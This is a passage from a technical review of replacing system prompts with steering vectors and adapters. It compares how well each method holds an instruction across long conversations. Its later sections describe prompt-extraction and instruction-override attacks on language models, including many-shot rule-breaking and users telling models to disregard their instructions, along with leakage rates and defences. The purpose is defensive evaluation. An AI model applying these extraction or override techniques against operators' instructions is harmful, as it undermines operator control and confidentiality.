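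Llama may have been more vulnerable from the start, because the plain model already produced degenerate replies 2.9% of the time. In Huang and Wei's simplified analysis, each training step changes a small tail roughly in proportion to its current size, so a model that starts with a larger tail would drift faster. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers a weaker hint that the model matters. Of the 29 trained models that degenerated in its experiments, 25 were versions of Llama-3.1 trained on a single dataset with several methods. But those models failed differently, by giving the same answer to many questions rather than writing gibberish.

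The 64-token limit shows that the gibberish enters through unlikely tokens, but it doesn't show that the loss made those tokens more likely. Retraining Llama's adapter with an extra category for the tail would test that. Retraining might also improve the persona scores. The adapter learned from replies it had sampled at temperature 1, and if many of those replies were already gibberish, it had little sensible text to learn a persona from.

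## Conversations of ten and twenty turns

The prompted teacher's behaviour can weaken over a conversation, because a model tends to follow an instruction less closely the further back it was given. A student has to show the same decline to match the teacher, so a student that keeps up the behaviour may be departing from its teacher.

### How far the prompted model drifts

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) made the measurement closest to an operator's situation. They gave eleven models one instruction in the first turn, such as to avoid pronouns, and used a language model to judge whether each of 50 replies followed it. Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%.

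In another condition, the researchers replaced the instruction every ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, so distance from the instruction seems to matter more than the length of the conversation. Accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first turn, so length probably matters too. When a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the researchers used a sliding window, which may have cut out the instruction in some cases.

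Personas can fade much further. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school. Judges rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 messages, half of them from the persona, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the whole persona description three times slowed the decline by 35%, but the score still ended at 13.2. Some of the fall may reflect the topic by then, since the judges saw only the latest four messages.

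Other results show much less drift. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven recent models on standing rules. Average success barely changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. DeepSeek V4 Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded only 62.4% of the time and accounted for more than half of all the failures. Zhu and Yuan also branched each conversation, asking the model for its next answer in one branch and for a statement of the rule in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule, so fading attention to the instruction can't fully explain them.

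The amount of drift therefore depends on the model and the kind of instruction, so a tester has to measure it for the teacher being copied. The tester also has to choose whether that teacher gets the instruction once or every turn. Suppose a model told once not to give investment advice refuses 95% of requests for it in the first turn and 70% in the twentieth. A student that refuses 95% throughout is 25 points away from that teacher by the twentieth turn. If the operator had repeated the instruction every turn and the teacher had stayed at 95%, the same student would match its refusal rate. Most operators would prefer the steadier student, but its steadiness improves on the original prompt and isn't evidence that the student copies it well.

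### DIAL over ten turns

*DIAL* includes a test with both kinds of teacher. For each held-out concept, the researchers put ten AxBench requests in one conversation and kept every reply in the context. They had trained the adapter only on single exchanges, and they ran it at level 2, a setting meant to go beyond the ordinary prompted model.

In the first condition, each method received the concept once. The prompted model got it in the first user message, while DIAL's adapter kept the text and went on editing every token. The researchers also tested DIAL-LoRA, which learned from the same kind of teacher but stores what it learned in a small addition to the model's weights. It reads the concept and level from a line at the start of its first reply. Two language models scored the replies from 0 to 2:

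| Concept given once | Concept score, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 | Overall score, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| DIAL-LoRA | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The overall score also counts relevance and fluency, so it can exceed the concept score.

DIAL clearly expresses the concept for the longest time, but it matches the model prompted once less closely after the first turn. Its concept score is 0.11 above the prompted model's in the first turn and 0.49 above it in the second and tenth. By turn 10, DIAL-LoRA's score is only 0.06 away from the prompted model's, but the plain model, which has no intervention, scores 0.16 and is the closest match of all. A small gap at that turn therefore doesn't show whether a student learned the instruction.

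The prompted model loses more than half of its score between the first and second turns, which seems too sudden for a gradual loss of influence. The model may have treated the prompt as part of the first request only. Zhu and Yuan make this distinction between a request for a Spanish restaurant and a rule to recommend only Spanish restaurants for the rest of the search. A prompt that said it applied to every reply might have lasted longer, which would have reduced DIAL's lead.

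In the second condition, the researchers restated the concept every turn. At turn 10, the prompted model now scored 1.27 for the concept and 1.34 overall. DIAL-LoRA, with its line at the start of every reply, scored 1.35 and 1.36. Its scores therefore collapsed in the first condition because that line stopped affecting its replies, not because what it had learned was stored in the weights. Prompting combined with DIAL scored 1.62 and 1.47. At turn 10, DIAL alone scored 0.58 lower for the concept than the restated prompt.

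This shortfall is mostly a failure to generalise. Over turns 2 to 10, DIAL scored 0.65 lower than it did on the same requests asked alone, so the drop came from the earlier conversation rather than the difficulty of the requests. The activation that the adapter edits reflects the whole conversation, and the adapter was never trained on activations like that. The adapter's own memory covers only the last 16 tokens however long the conversation is, so earlier turns don't displace the instruction there.

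Training on longer contexts largely fixed the problem. The researchers put one to four unrelated earlier turns, of 200 to 700 tokens, in front of half the training requests and changed nothing else. The new adapter's overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 across all ten turns, so the original design had enough capacity for conversations of this length. Training took 12.0 GPU-hours instead of 4.06. The same change did not help DIAL-LoRA when it received its line only once; its overall score at turn 10 was 0.12.

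At turn 10, the retrained adapter scores at least 1.08 points above the prompt given once, but may be within a hundredth of a point of the restated prompt. It is either the worst copy in the experiment or one of the best, depending on which of the two the operator wanted to copy. The match with the restated prompt is only between average scores. A level-1 student would be a fairer test, but the researchers didn't run one over ten turns.

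### Twenty turns with fixed vectors

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, ran longer conversations with Qwen3-8B. For each method, they held six conversations for each of five AxBench concepts, including textures, islands and negative reviews of art. Each conversation began with an ordinary request, followed by 19 fixed follow-ups that named no subject and relied on the model's earlier replies. The prompted model had a system prompt telling it to focus on including the concept "throughout your responses".

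Xenos and colleagues derived all the steering methods from activations on examples labelled by concept, so none was fitted to imitate the system prompt. DIAL and DIAL-LoRA, by contrast, learned from a prompted teacher. The experiment tests how well steering lasts and compares it with the system prompt as an alternative method.

Their own method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), tries to remove whatever else the examples happen to have in common. If most of the examples about textures also concern cooking, a difference in means will push the model towards cooking as well. CCS starts from the distance between the concept's average activation $\mu_t$ and the average $\mu_G$ across all concepts. It then keeps only the part that lies in selected directions:

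$$v_t = P_t(\mu_t - \mu_G)$$

The projection $P_t$ keeps the directions in which this concept's examples spread out from $\mu_G$ most, relative to examples of the other concepts. In a check on ten concepts, when the researchers drew about 90% of the examples from a single group of topics, the vector without the projection lost 46% of its AxBench score and CCS lost 12%.

They chose each method's settings using only the first turn. The table gives the percentage of replies that a judge rated at least 1 out of 2 for the concept, for fluency, and for both. Each pair of percentages compares the average of the first three turns with the average of the last three.

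| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| CCS | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Difference in means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

Linear-AcT rescales and shifts activations in several layers so that their distribution resembles the distribution for the concept. Three other methods, including two that also add a fixed vector, had 4% or less in the last column.

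The prompted model drifts here too, but far more slowly than in DIAL's test. The wording of the system prompt probably helps, since it explicitly covers later replies. The follow-ups may also help, because asking the model to expand on a reply that mentions islands can lead it to say more about them, whereas each of DIAL's requests started afresh.

CCS overtakes the system prompt by the end, but its nine-point lead is only about eight replies out of 90, from just 30 conversations, so chance could easily account for it. The two methods differ much more clearly in how they fail. The prompted model stays fluent but drops the concept in 29% of its late replies, while CCS almost never drops the concept but is not fluent in 17% of its late replies. Their combined scores cross somewhere before the end, and at that point the combined score would show a perfect match even though one model is losing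 the concept and the other is losing fluency.

Only 36% of the simple vector's early replies passed both tests. Its score then fell by 72%, much more than the 29% for Linear-AcT, 22% for the prompt and 14% for CCS. Its replies expressed the concept as often at the end as at the beginning, and nearly all of the decline was in fluency. Xenos and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to loops of repeated text.

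### Edits that stay in the cache

A model caches the keys and values that its attention layers computed for earlier tokens to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token. Steering changes what goes into this cache. Xenos and colleagues edited Qwen3-8B at layer 21, so every later layer computed its keys and values from edited activations. These keys and values stay in the cache when the turn ends. Tokens in later turns attend to them, and the activations of those tokens are also edited.

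A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size of this second dose. Suppose steering adds a vector $v$ to every token the model writes, and ignore normalisation and any change in the attention weights. Each edited token's stored value then contains an extra $W_V v$, where $W_V$ is the matrix that turns activations into values. If a new token gives a share $s$ of its attention to edited tokens, the head's output shifts by

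$$s\,W_V v$$

With questions of 30 tokens, replies of 300 and attention spread evenly, $s$ is zero at the start of the first reply, 83% at the start of the second and 90% at the start of the twentieth. Nearly all of the build-up happens within the first reply, and it can never exceed $W_V v$. Tuning a vector on single replies therefore already covers most of the build-up by the end of a long reply, so the build-up can't easily explain a decline that continues for twenty turns.

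The text itself can keep the decline going. If steering makes a phrase more likely, the phrase enters the context, and language models readily repeat what is already there. Steering favours the phrase again on the next turn, and each repetition makes another more likely. Xenos and colleagues always took the most probable token and applied no repetition penalty, so nothing would break a loop once it had formed. Random sampling might have made the simple vector look better. To separate the effect of the text from that of the cache, a tester could recompute the cache from the plain text before each turn. Any repetition that remained would have to come from the text.

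A prompted model also stores activations that its instruction has influenced, so stored effects alone don't make a steered model depart from its teacher. But steering can overshoot when a vector computed on isolated replies is added at full strength to a token that has already picked up part of the effect from earlier turns. Suppose the right position along the steering direction is 3. Adding 3 is correct for an ordinary token that starts at 0, but if earlier steered replies have already moved the token to 2, adding 3 takes it to 5.

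An intervention can avoid this by first checking where the token is. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that edit a token only if it falls on the wrong side of a boundary. One moves it to a fixed target and the other reflects it across the boundary, so a token just short of the boundary barely moves. With a boundary at 1, both would leave the token at 2 alone. DIAL's threshold works similarly, but its adapter computes a new one for every token.

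Herbster and colleagues compared these methods with a fixed vector in Llama-3.3-70B. They derived the steering direction from the model's own replies under opposing system prompts, one honest and one deceptive, or one compassionate and one dismissive. This is closer to copying a prompt than CCS is, but the harmful prompt stayed in context during the tests, so steering had to overcome it. A second copy of the model played the user for five turns in each of 20 conversations about honesty and ten turns in each of 40 about compassion.

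All three methods kept up the intended trait. The fixed vector produced the most repetition, both in sentences that resembled earlier ones and in four-word sequences from earlier turns. The reflecting method produced the least, and in the honesty conversations its level was about the same as that of the unsteered model with the honest prompt. The unsteered model is a useful baseline because any model repeats itself more as a conversation grows. In the compassion conversations, responses also became less coherent over the ten turns with the fixed vector, but not with the other two methods. These results fit the explanation that a fixed vector overshoots on tokens that already carry the trait, though the researchers didn't measure how much of the effect came from stored activations.

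An intervention that acts only on the first few tokens of each reply would leave fewer edits in the cache. Xenos and colleagues suggest weakening the steering gradually in conversations of more than 20 turns. This might protect fluency, and it would also bring a student closer to a teacher whose prompt is losing its effect.

### Agreement at each turn

In both the ten-turn and twenty-turn tests, each model continued from its own earlier replies, so by the last turn the student and the prompted model were responding to different conversations. The tests therefore don't compare their replies to the same conversation. The prompted model's drift may also reinforce itself, since a reply without the concept sets an example for the next.

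For single replies, Herbster and colleagues calculated the average negative log-probability per token of each steered reply under the unsteered model with the good prompt. A tester could do the same at every turn of a conversation the student has written. This score alone would favor a student that repeats itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Subtracting the student's own negative log-probability for the same text removes that advantage, and for replies sampled at random the result estimates the reverse KL divergence from the teacher. Running the calculation once with the prompt only at the start and once with it restated each turn would give a separate result for each teacher.

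Changes of topic need their own test. DIAL's conversations moved from one request to another, but every request was an opportunity to express the concept. The rule about investment advice should affect a question about shares, leave the next twelve questions about cooking alone, and apply again when the user asks about pensions. A fixed vector might weaken by then, or its traces in the cache might affect the answers about cooking. The operator might also switch the intervention off halfway through, which stops new edits but leaves the earlier ones in the cache and the steered replies in the conversation.

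Neither test involved tools. A model that searches the web or runs code may receive thousands of tokens between replies, in formats unlike conversation. DIAL's improved training added histories of at most four turns of ordinary conversation.

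## Adversarial inputs: overriding the instruction and extracting the prompt

The users in those conversations never tried to defeat the instruction. A hostile user might try to override it, for example by getting investment advice out of a model told not to give any, or might try to extract the prompt, which the operator wants to keep private. Resistance to one attack doesn't guarantee resistance to the other. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a detector built for override attacks on a set of extraction attempts, and it caught only 38.3% of them.

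### What changes when the text is gone

Extraction relies on the model's ability to repeat text in its context. Developers can't remove that ability because summarising and quoting depend on it. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, and at least 81% of those on each platform leaked their system prompts. About half of the developers whose applications leaked had instructed the model not to reveal the prompt. If an intervention replaces the prompt, the model has no prompt text to quote, but it still behaves as the prompt required, and an attacker can infer part of the prompt from that behaviour.

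Overriding works differently because the model's attention is divided between the prompt's tokens and the user's. In the extraction attacks that Yang and colleagues examined, the model tended to attend less to the protective instruction, relative to the attacker's message, when the attack succeeded than when it failed. This difference was present from the first token of the reply. The instruction's share of attention tends to fall as the context grows, and it falls further if a hostile message adds heavily weighted tokens.

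A fixed steering vector doesn't lose strength this way in the layer where the model adds it. But later layers still process the user's words, which may shift the activations in another direction by more than the vector shifts them. A rule that computes the steering strength from the current activation, as PSR does, could also set the wrong strength if the attack produces activations unlike those in the fitting data.

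Adding attacks to the fitting data can teach the student to recite the prompt, because a prompted teacher sometimes answers an extraction attempt by quoting it. Leaving the attacks out avoids this, but then nothing in the fitting data determines how the student responds to an attack.

### SysVec: a system prompt stored as a vector

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Steal Nothing*, developed SysVec to prevent extraction. For each question $x$, they collected a reply $y_w$ from the prompted model and a reply $y_l$ from the plain model. They then trained one vector, added in a single middle layer, to favour the first reply over the second:

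$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_S(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_S(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_S$ is the steered model, $p_0$ is the plain model, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The number $\beta$ controls how far training moves the student from the plain model.

This objective matches the teacher only in a special case. Suppose the student could represent any distribution and the replies were random samples. The loss is lowest when the student's preference between two replies equals the log-odds that the first came from the prompted model $p_T$ and the second from the plain one. Solving for the student gives

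$$p_S(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)^{1-1/\beta}\; p_T(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}$$

This is the formula for DIAL's guided teacher at level $1/\beta$, applied to whole replies. With $\beta = 1$ the target is the prompted model, and with a smaller $\beta$ it is an exaggerated version of that model. A value of 0.1, which is common for such losses, would set the level to 10. A single vector probably can't get close to that target, but the training still pushes it toward a stronger effect than the prompt's.

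The prompts came from five real ChatGPT applications, including a Dungeons & Dragons game master and a tutor in Stoic philosophy, and ranged from 261 to 996 tokens. For each one, Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 1,000 questions, using 800 for fitting and 200 for testing. GPT-4o also rated each reply from 1 to 10 on how well it answered the question and obeyed the original prompt. Llama-3-8B averaged 7.35 with the written prompt, 7.32 with the vector and 3.49 with neither. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, it scored less than one percentage point lower with the vector than with the written prompt.

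They also had a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, write 200 new questions from the same request. On these, the vector scored 0.23 points below the written prompt in Llama-2-7B, 0.08 below in Llama-3-8B and 0.37 below in Mistral-7B. These losses are small, but the test changed only which model wrote the questions, which is a small shift. The ratings measure how well the replies obey the prompt, not how similar they are to the prompted model's replies.

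In a long-conversation test on Llama-2, the model with the vector still scored 7.74 at round 15, while the text-prompted model got the lowest possible score on every question. Cao and colleagues say the text-prompted model forgot its prompt. But it was repeating irrelevant text, which looks more like a breakdown than forgetting. Llama-2 can process only 4,096 tokens, and the longest prompt takes up almost a quarter of them, so the text-prompted conversations may have reached that limit sooner.

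### How much an attacker could recover

For extraction, GPT-4o rated the similarity between what the attacker obtained and the true prompt, again from 1 to 10. The ten attacks ranged from simple requests to text optimised by a program. These are the scores for the most successful attack in each condition:

| Model | Written prompt, no defence | SysVec |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.14 | 3.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.43 | 3.56 |
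| Mistral-7B | 7.44 | 3.73 |

Forcing the model to begin its reply as if it would comply didn't help the attacker much either. With this addition, no attack on SysVec scored above 2.30 in the two models tested.

The protection seems to come from removing the prompt's text rather than from using a vector. When Cao and colleagues trained the prompt's effect into a small addition to Llama-3's weights, the average leakage was 2.98, almost the same as SysVec's 2.94. It is harder to tell how much of the prompt is revealed at a score near 3. An attacker can guess something about a game master's prompt from the way the game master talks, and the comparison doesn't include a score for the plain model, which has no prompt to reveal.

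An attacker may not need a prompt's text to copy its behaviour. In a test with one prompt, Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the same model and could see the service's output probabilities. The attacker trained a second vector to imitate the service's vector, and it scored 6.89 for quality, compared with 7.80 for the original. Turning the stolen vector back into a written prompt worked badly, scoring 3.35. SysVec therefore hid the prompt's wording much better than its behaviour, which may be what a competitor wants to copy.

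### Low leakage and a poor copy

Yang and colleagues tested SysVec on a broader benchmark with 50 system prompts, about 5,000 ordinary questions and 200 extraction attempts per model. One of their measures, functional consistency, is closer to a measure of fidelity than any in the original study, because a judge compares each reply with the undefended prompted model's reply. The table shows scores for SysVec and for a written prompt that includes a protective instruction. Scores run from 1 to 10, and higher is better except for leakage.

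| Model | Leakage: written / SysVec | Quality: written / SysVec | Consistency: written / SysVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.73 / 1.08 | 7.29 / 3.98 | 6.61 / 5.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.14 / 1.11 | 7.64 / 4.36 | 7.32 / 5.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.76 / 1.95 | 6.64 / 4.13 | 7.13 / 5.12 |

Even the written prompt scores only about 7 for consistency, presumably because the added instruction and random sampling change the replies. SysVec scores 1.6 to 2.0 points lower, so its replies to ordinary questions differ noticeably from the prompted model's.

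The quality scores are far below those in the original study, where the vector scored nearly as high as the prompt. Yang and colleagues explain that a finite set of example replies can't cover everything a complex system prompt does. This explanation would make the gap a failure to generalise, but without scores on the fitting questions, underfitting is just as possible. The prompts and judging also differed between the studies.

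SysVec may leak very little partly because it imitates the prompt poorly. Its quality scores of about 4 aren't far above the 3.49 that Llama-3 scored with no prompt in the original study. A vector that encoded nothing from the prompt would have nothing to leak, so an extraction score means little without a quality score.

Yang and colleagues also reduced leakage without removing the prompt. Their defence, AREA, adds a few trained input vectors after the protective instruction. Leakage fell to between 1.40 and 2.06, while consistency stayed between 6.31 and 6.87. The protection weakened when they repeatedly refined the attacks and selected the best by comparing the output with the true prompt, which real attackers couldn't do.

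### Telling the model to break the rule

One of SysVec's design goals was to prevent user input from overwriting the vector, but its main experiments test extraction rather than overriding. The closest test added a written instruction to answer in French, which Llama-3 obeyed 91.0% of the time with the vector and 92.5% with the written prompt. Text in the context can therefore still change what a SysVec model does, although a harmless extra instruction is much easier to follow than one that contradicts the original prompt.

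In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested overriding directly on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), learned from pairs of replies instead of imitating a prompt. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 pairs, each with one reply that contained the concept and one that didn't. The researchers trained a vector so that adding it made the model favour the reply with the concept, and removing its direction from the activations made the model favour the other reply. To suppress a concept, they applied the vector at a negative strength.

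The researchers fitted the vector to another model's examples of a behaviour, then reversed it to prevent that behaviour. They did not fit it to imitate a prompted Gemma, let alone one whose prompt prohibited the concept. Their results show how well steering can withstand an attack, but a vector fitted to copy a prohibition might do better or worse.

Prompting suppressed the concept best in every model when requests invited the concept without attacking the instruction. To test attacks, Wu and colleagues chose 20 rules that a program could check and had the user explicitly tell the model to disregard its instructions. The scores run from 0 to 2 and combine obeying the rule, answering the request and writing fluently.

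| Test and method | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting requests: prompt | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Inviting requests: vector | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Direct override: prompt placed first | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Direct override: prompt placed last | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Direct override: vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The prompt did worse in the larger model, which Wu and colleagues attribute to that model being better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The vector withstood the attacks much better in both models. The two kinds of test used different concepts and scoring, so the table doesn't show exactly how much each method's performance fell under attack.

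Even so, the vector differs from the prompt in opposite directions on the two tests. In the 12B model, it scores 0.26 lower than the prompt on inviting requests and 0.44 higher under attack. These differences mostly cancel in an equally weighted average, which is 0.86 for the prompt and 0.95 for the vector.

Wu and colleagues also tried an attack that fills the context with examples of the model breaking its rule. In Gemma 3 12B, the vector resisted this attack far better than a prompt placed before the user's message and about as well as one placed after it. The best position for a prompt under this attack was therefore after the message, which had been the worst position under direct override. This may be because a prompt placed last stays close to the reply when the context is long, but the user's order to disregard instructions can also apply to a prompt that follows it.

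Placing the prompt last also made the model prone to revealing the prompt's text, so an operator who moved it there to protect it from being overridden would make extraction easier.

### Resistance from four tokens

A vector that is hard for users to override can also interfere with other tasks. Bao and colleagues tested their four-token vectors, which lost much of their effect in long contexts on the Gemma models, against requests that told the model to avoid the steered concept. They compared these vectors with prompts and with vectors applied to every token, averaging the results over 50 concepts.

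Prompting was the least resistant method. Full-strength vectors applied to every token and trained on preferences between replies were the most resistant, but they left the models almost unable to do mathematics. Gemma 2 9B solved 93.0% of a set of maths problems unaided, 88.6% with the prompt, 66.8% with the four-token vector and 4.2% with the vector on every token. Reducing the strength of the every-token vectors to 80% or 50% didn't remove the trade-off. Bao and colleagues conclude that the four-token vectors offer the better balance, although these vectors still reduce accuracy much more than the prompt does.

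These vectors don't copy a prompted model either, and the test doesn't establish whether the request to avoid the concept is an attack. Resisting the request is useful if an operator requires a safety warning in every answer and a user wants it removed, but unhelpful if a user who needs a plain recipe asks the model to stop mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. The prompted model complies with the user more often in both situations, and a score for the concept can't show when it was right to comply.

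### Robustness, fidelity and lost exceptions

As in long conversations, a student that follows the rule more often than the prompted model is safer but imitates it less faithfully. If the prompted model withholds investment advice in 40% of attacks and the student does so in 90%, they differ on at least half of the attacks. The operator must decide whether the student should match the prompted model under attack or only on ordinary requests.

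AREA's training makes this choice explicit. It penalises any KL divergence from the undefended prompted model on ordinary questions and trains the model to refuse extraction attempts. A developer could fit an intervention in the same way, with separate targets for the two kinds of input. The intervention would then have to match the prompted model only on ordinary inputs, and its robustness to adversarial inputs would come from training rather than chance.

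Resistance to overrides is less desirable when it occurs because the student didn't learn part of the instruction. A prompt may include an exception to a rule, such as "Do not give investment advice, except to licensed advisers who have signed in," or it may tell a role-playing model to drop the character if the user seems to be in danger. A student fitted mostly to cases where the rule applies might learn the rule without the exception.

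None of these studies reports testing whether a student keeps such exceptions. The nearest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tried a related method in three working agents. The method replaces the system prompt with trained input vectors. It preserved the behaviour of an agent with a simple persona but not of one with many complex rules. They did not test SysVec in these agents because the agent software couldn't add vectors inside the model. DIAL's adapter lost a different kind of limit. Phi-4 refused to adopt an evil persona when prompted, but the adapter partly produced that persona.

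If a student failed to reproduce an exception in the prompt, its average score over ordinary questions would barely change. If the exception applied to one question in a hundred, a dataset the size of SysVec's would contain eight relevant examples for fitting and two for testing. Scoring 1 instead of 8 on both test questions would lower the student's average by only 0.07 points.

A student that has lost the exception could even score higher on an attack test. If an attacker falsely claims to be a licensed adviser, the prompted model might accept the claim, while this student would refuse. But it would also refuse a real adviser who had signed in. To detect this, a tester has to include both users who qualify for the exception and users who only pretend to, and compare the student with the prompted model on each group separately.
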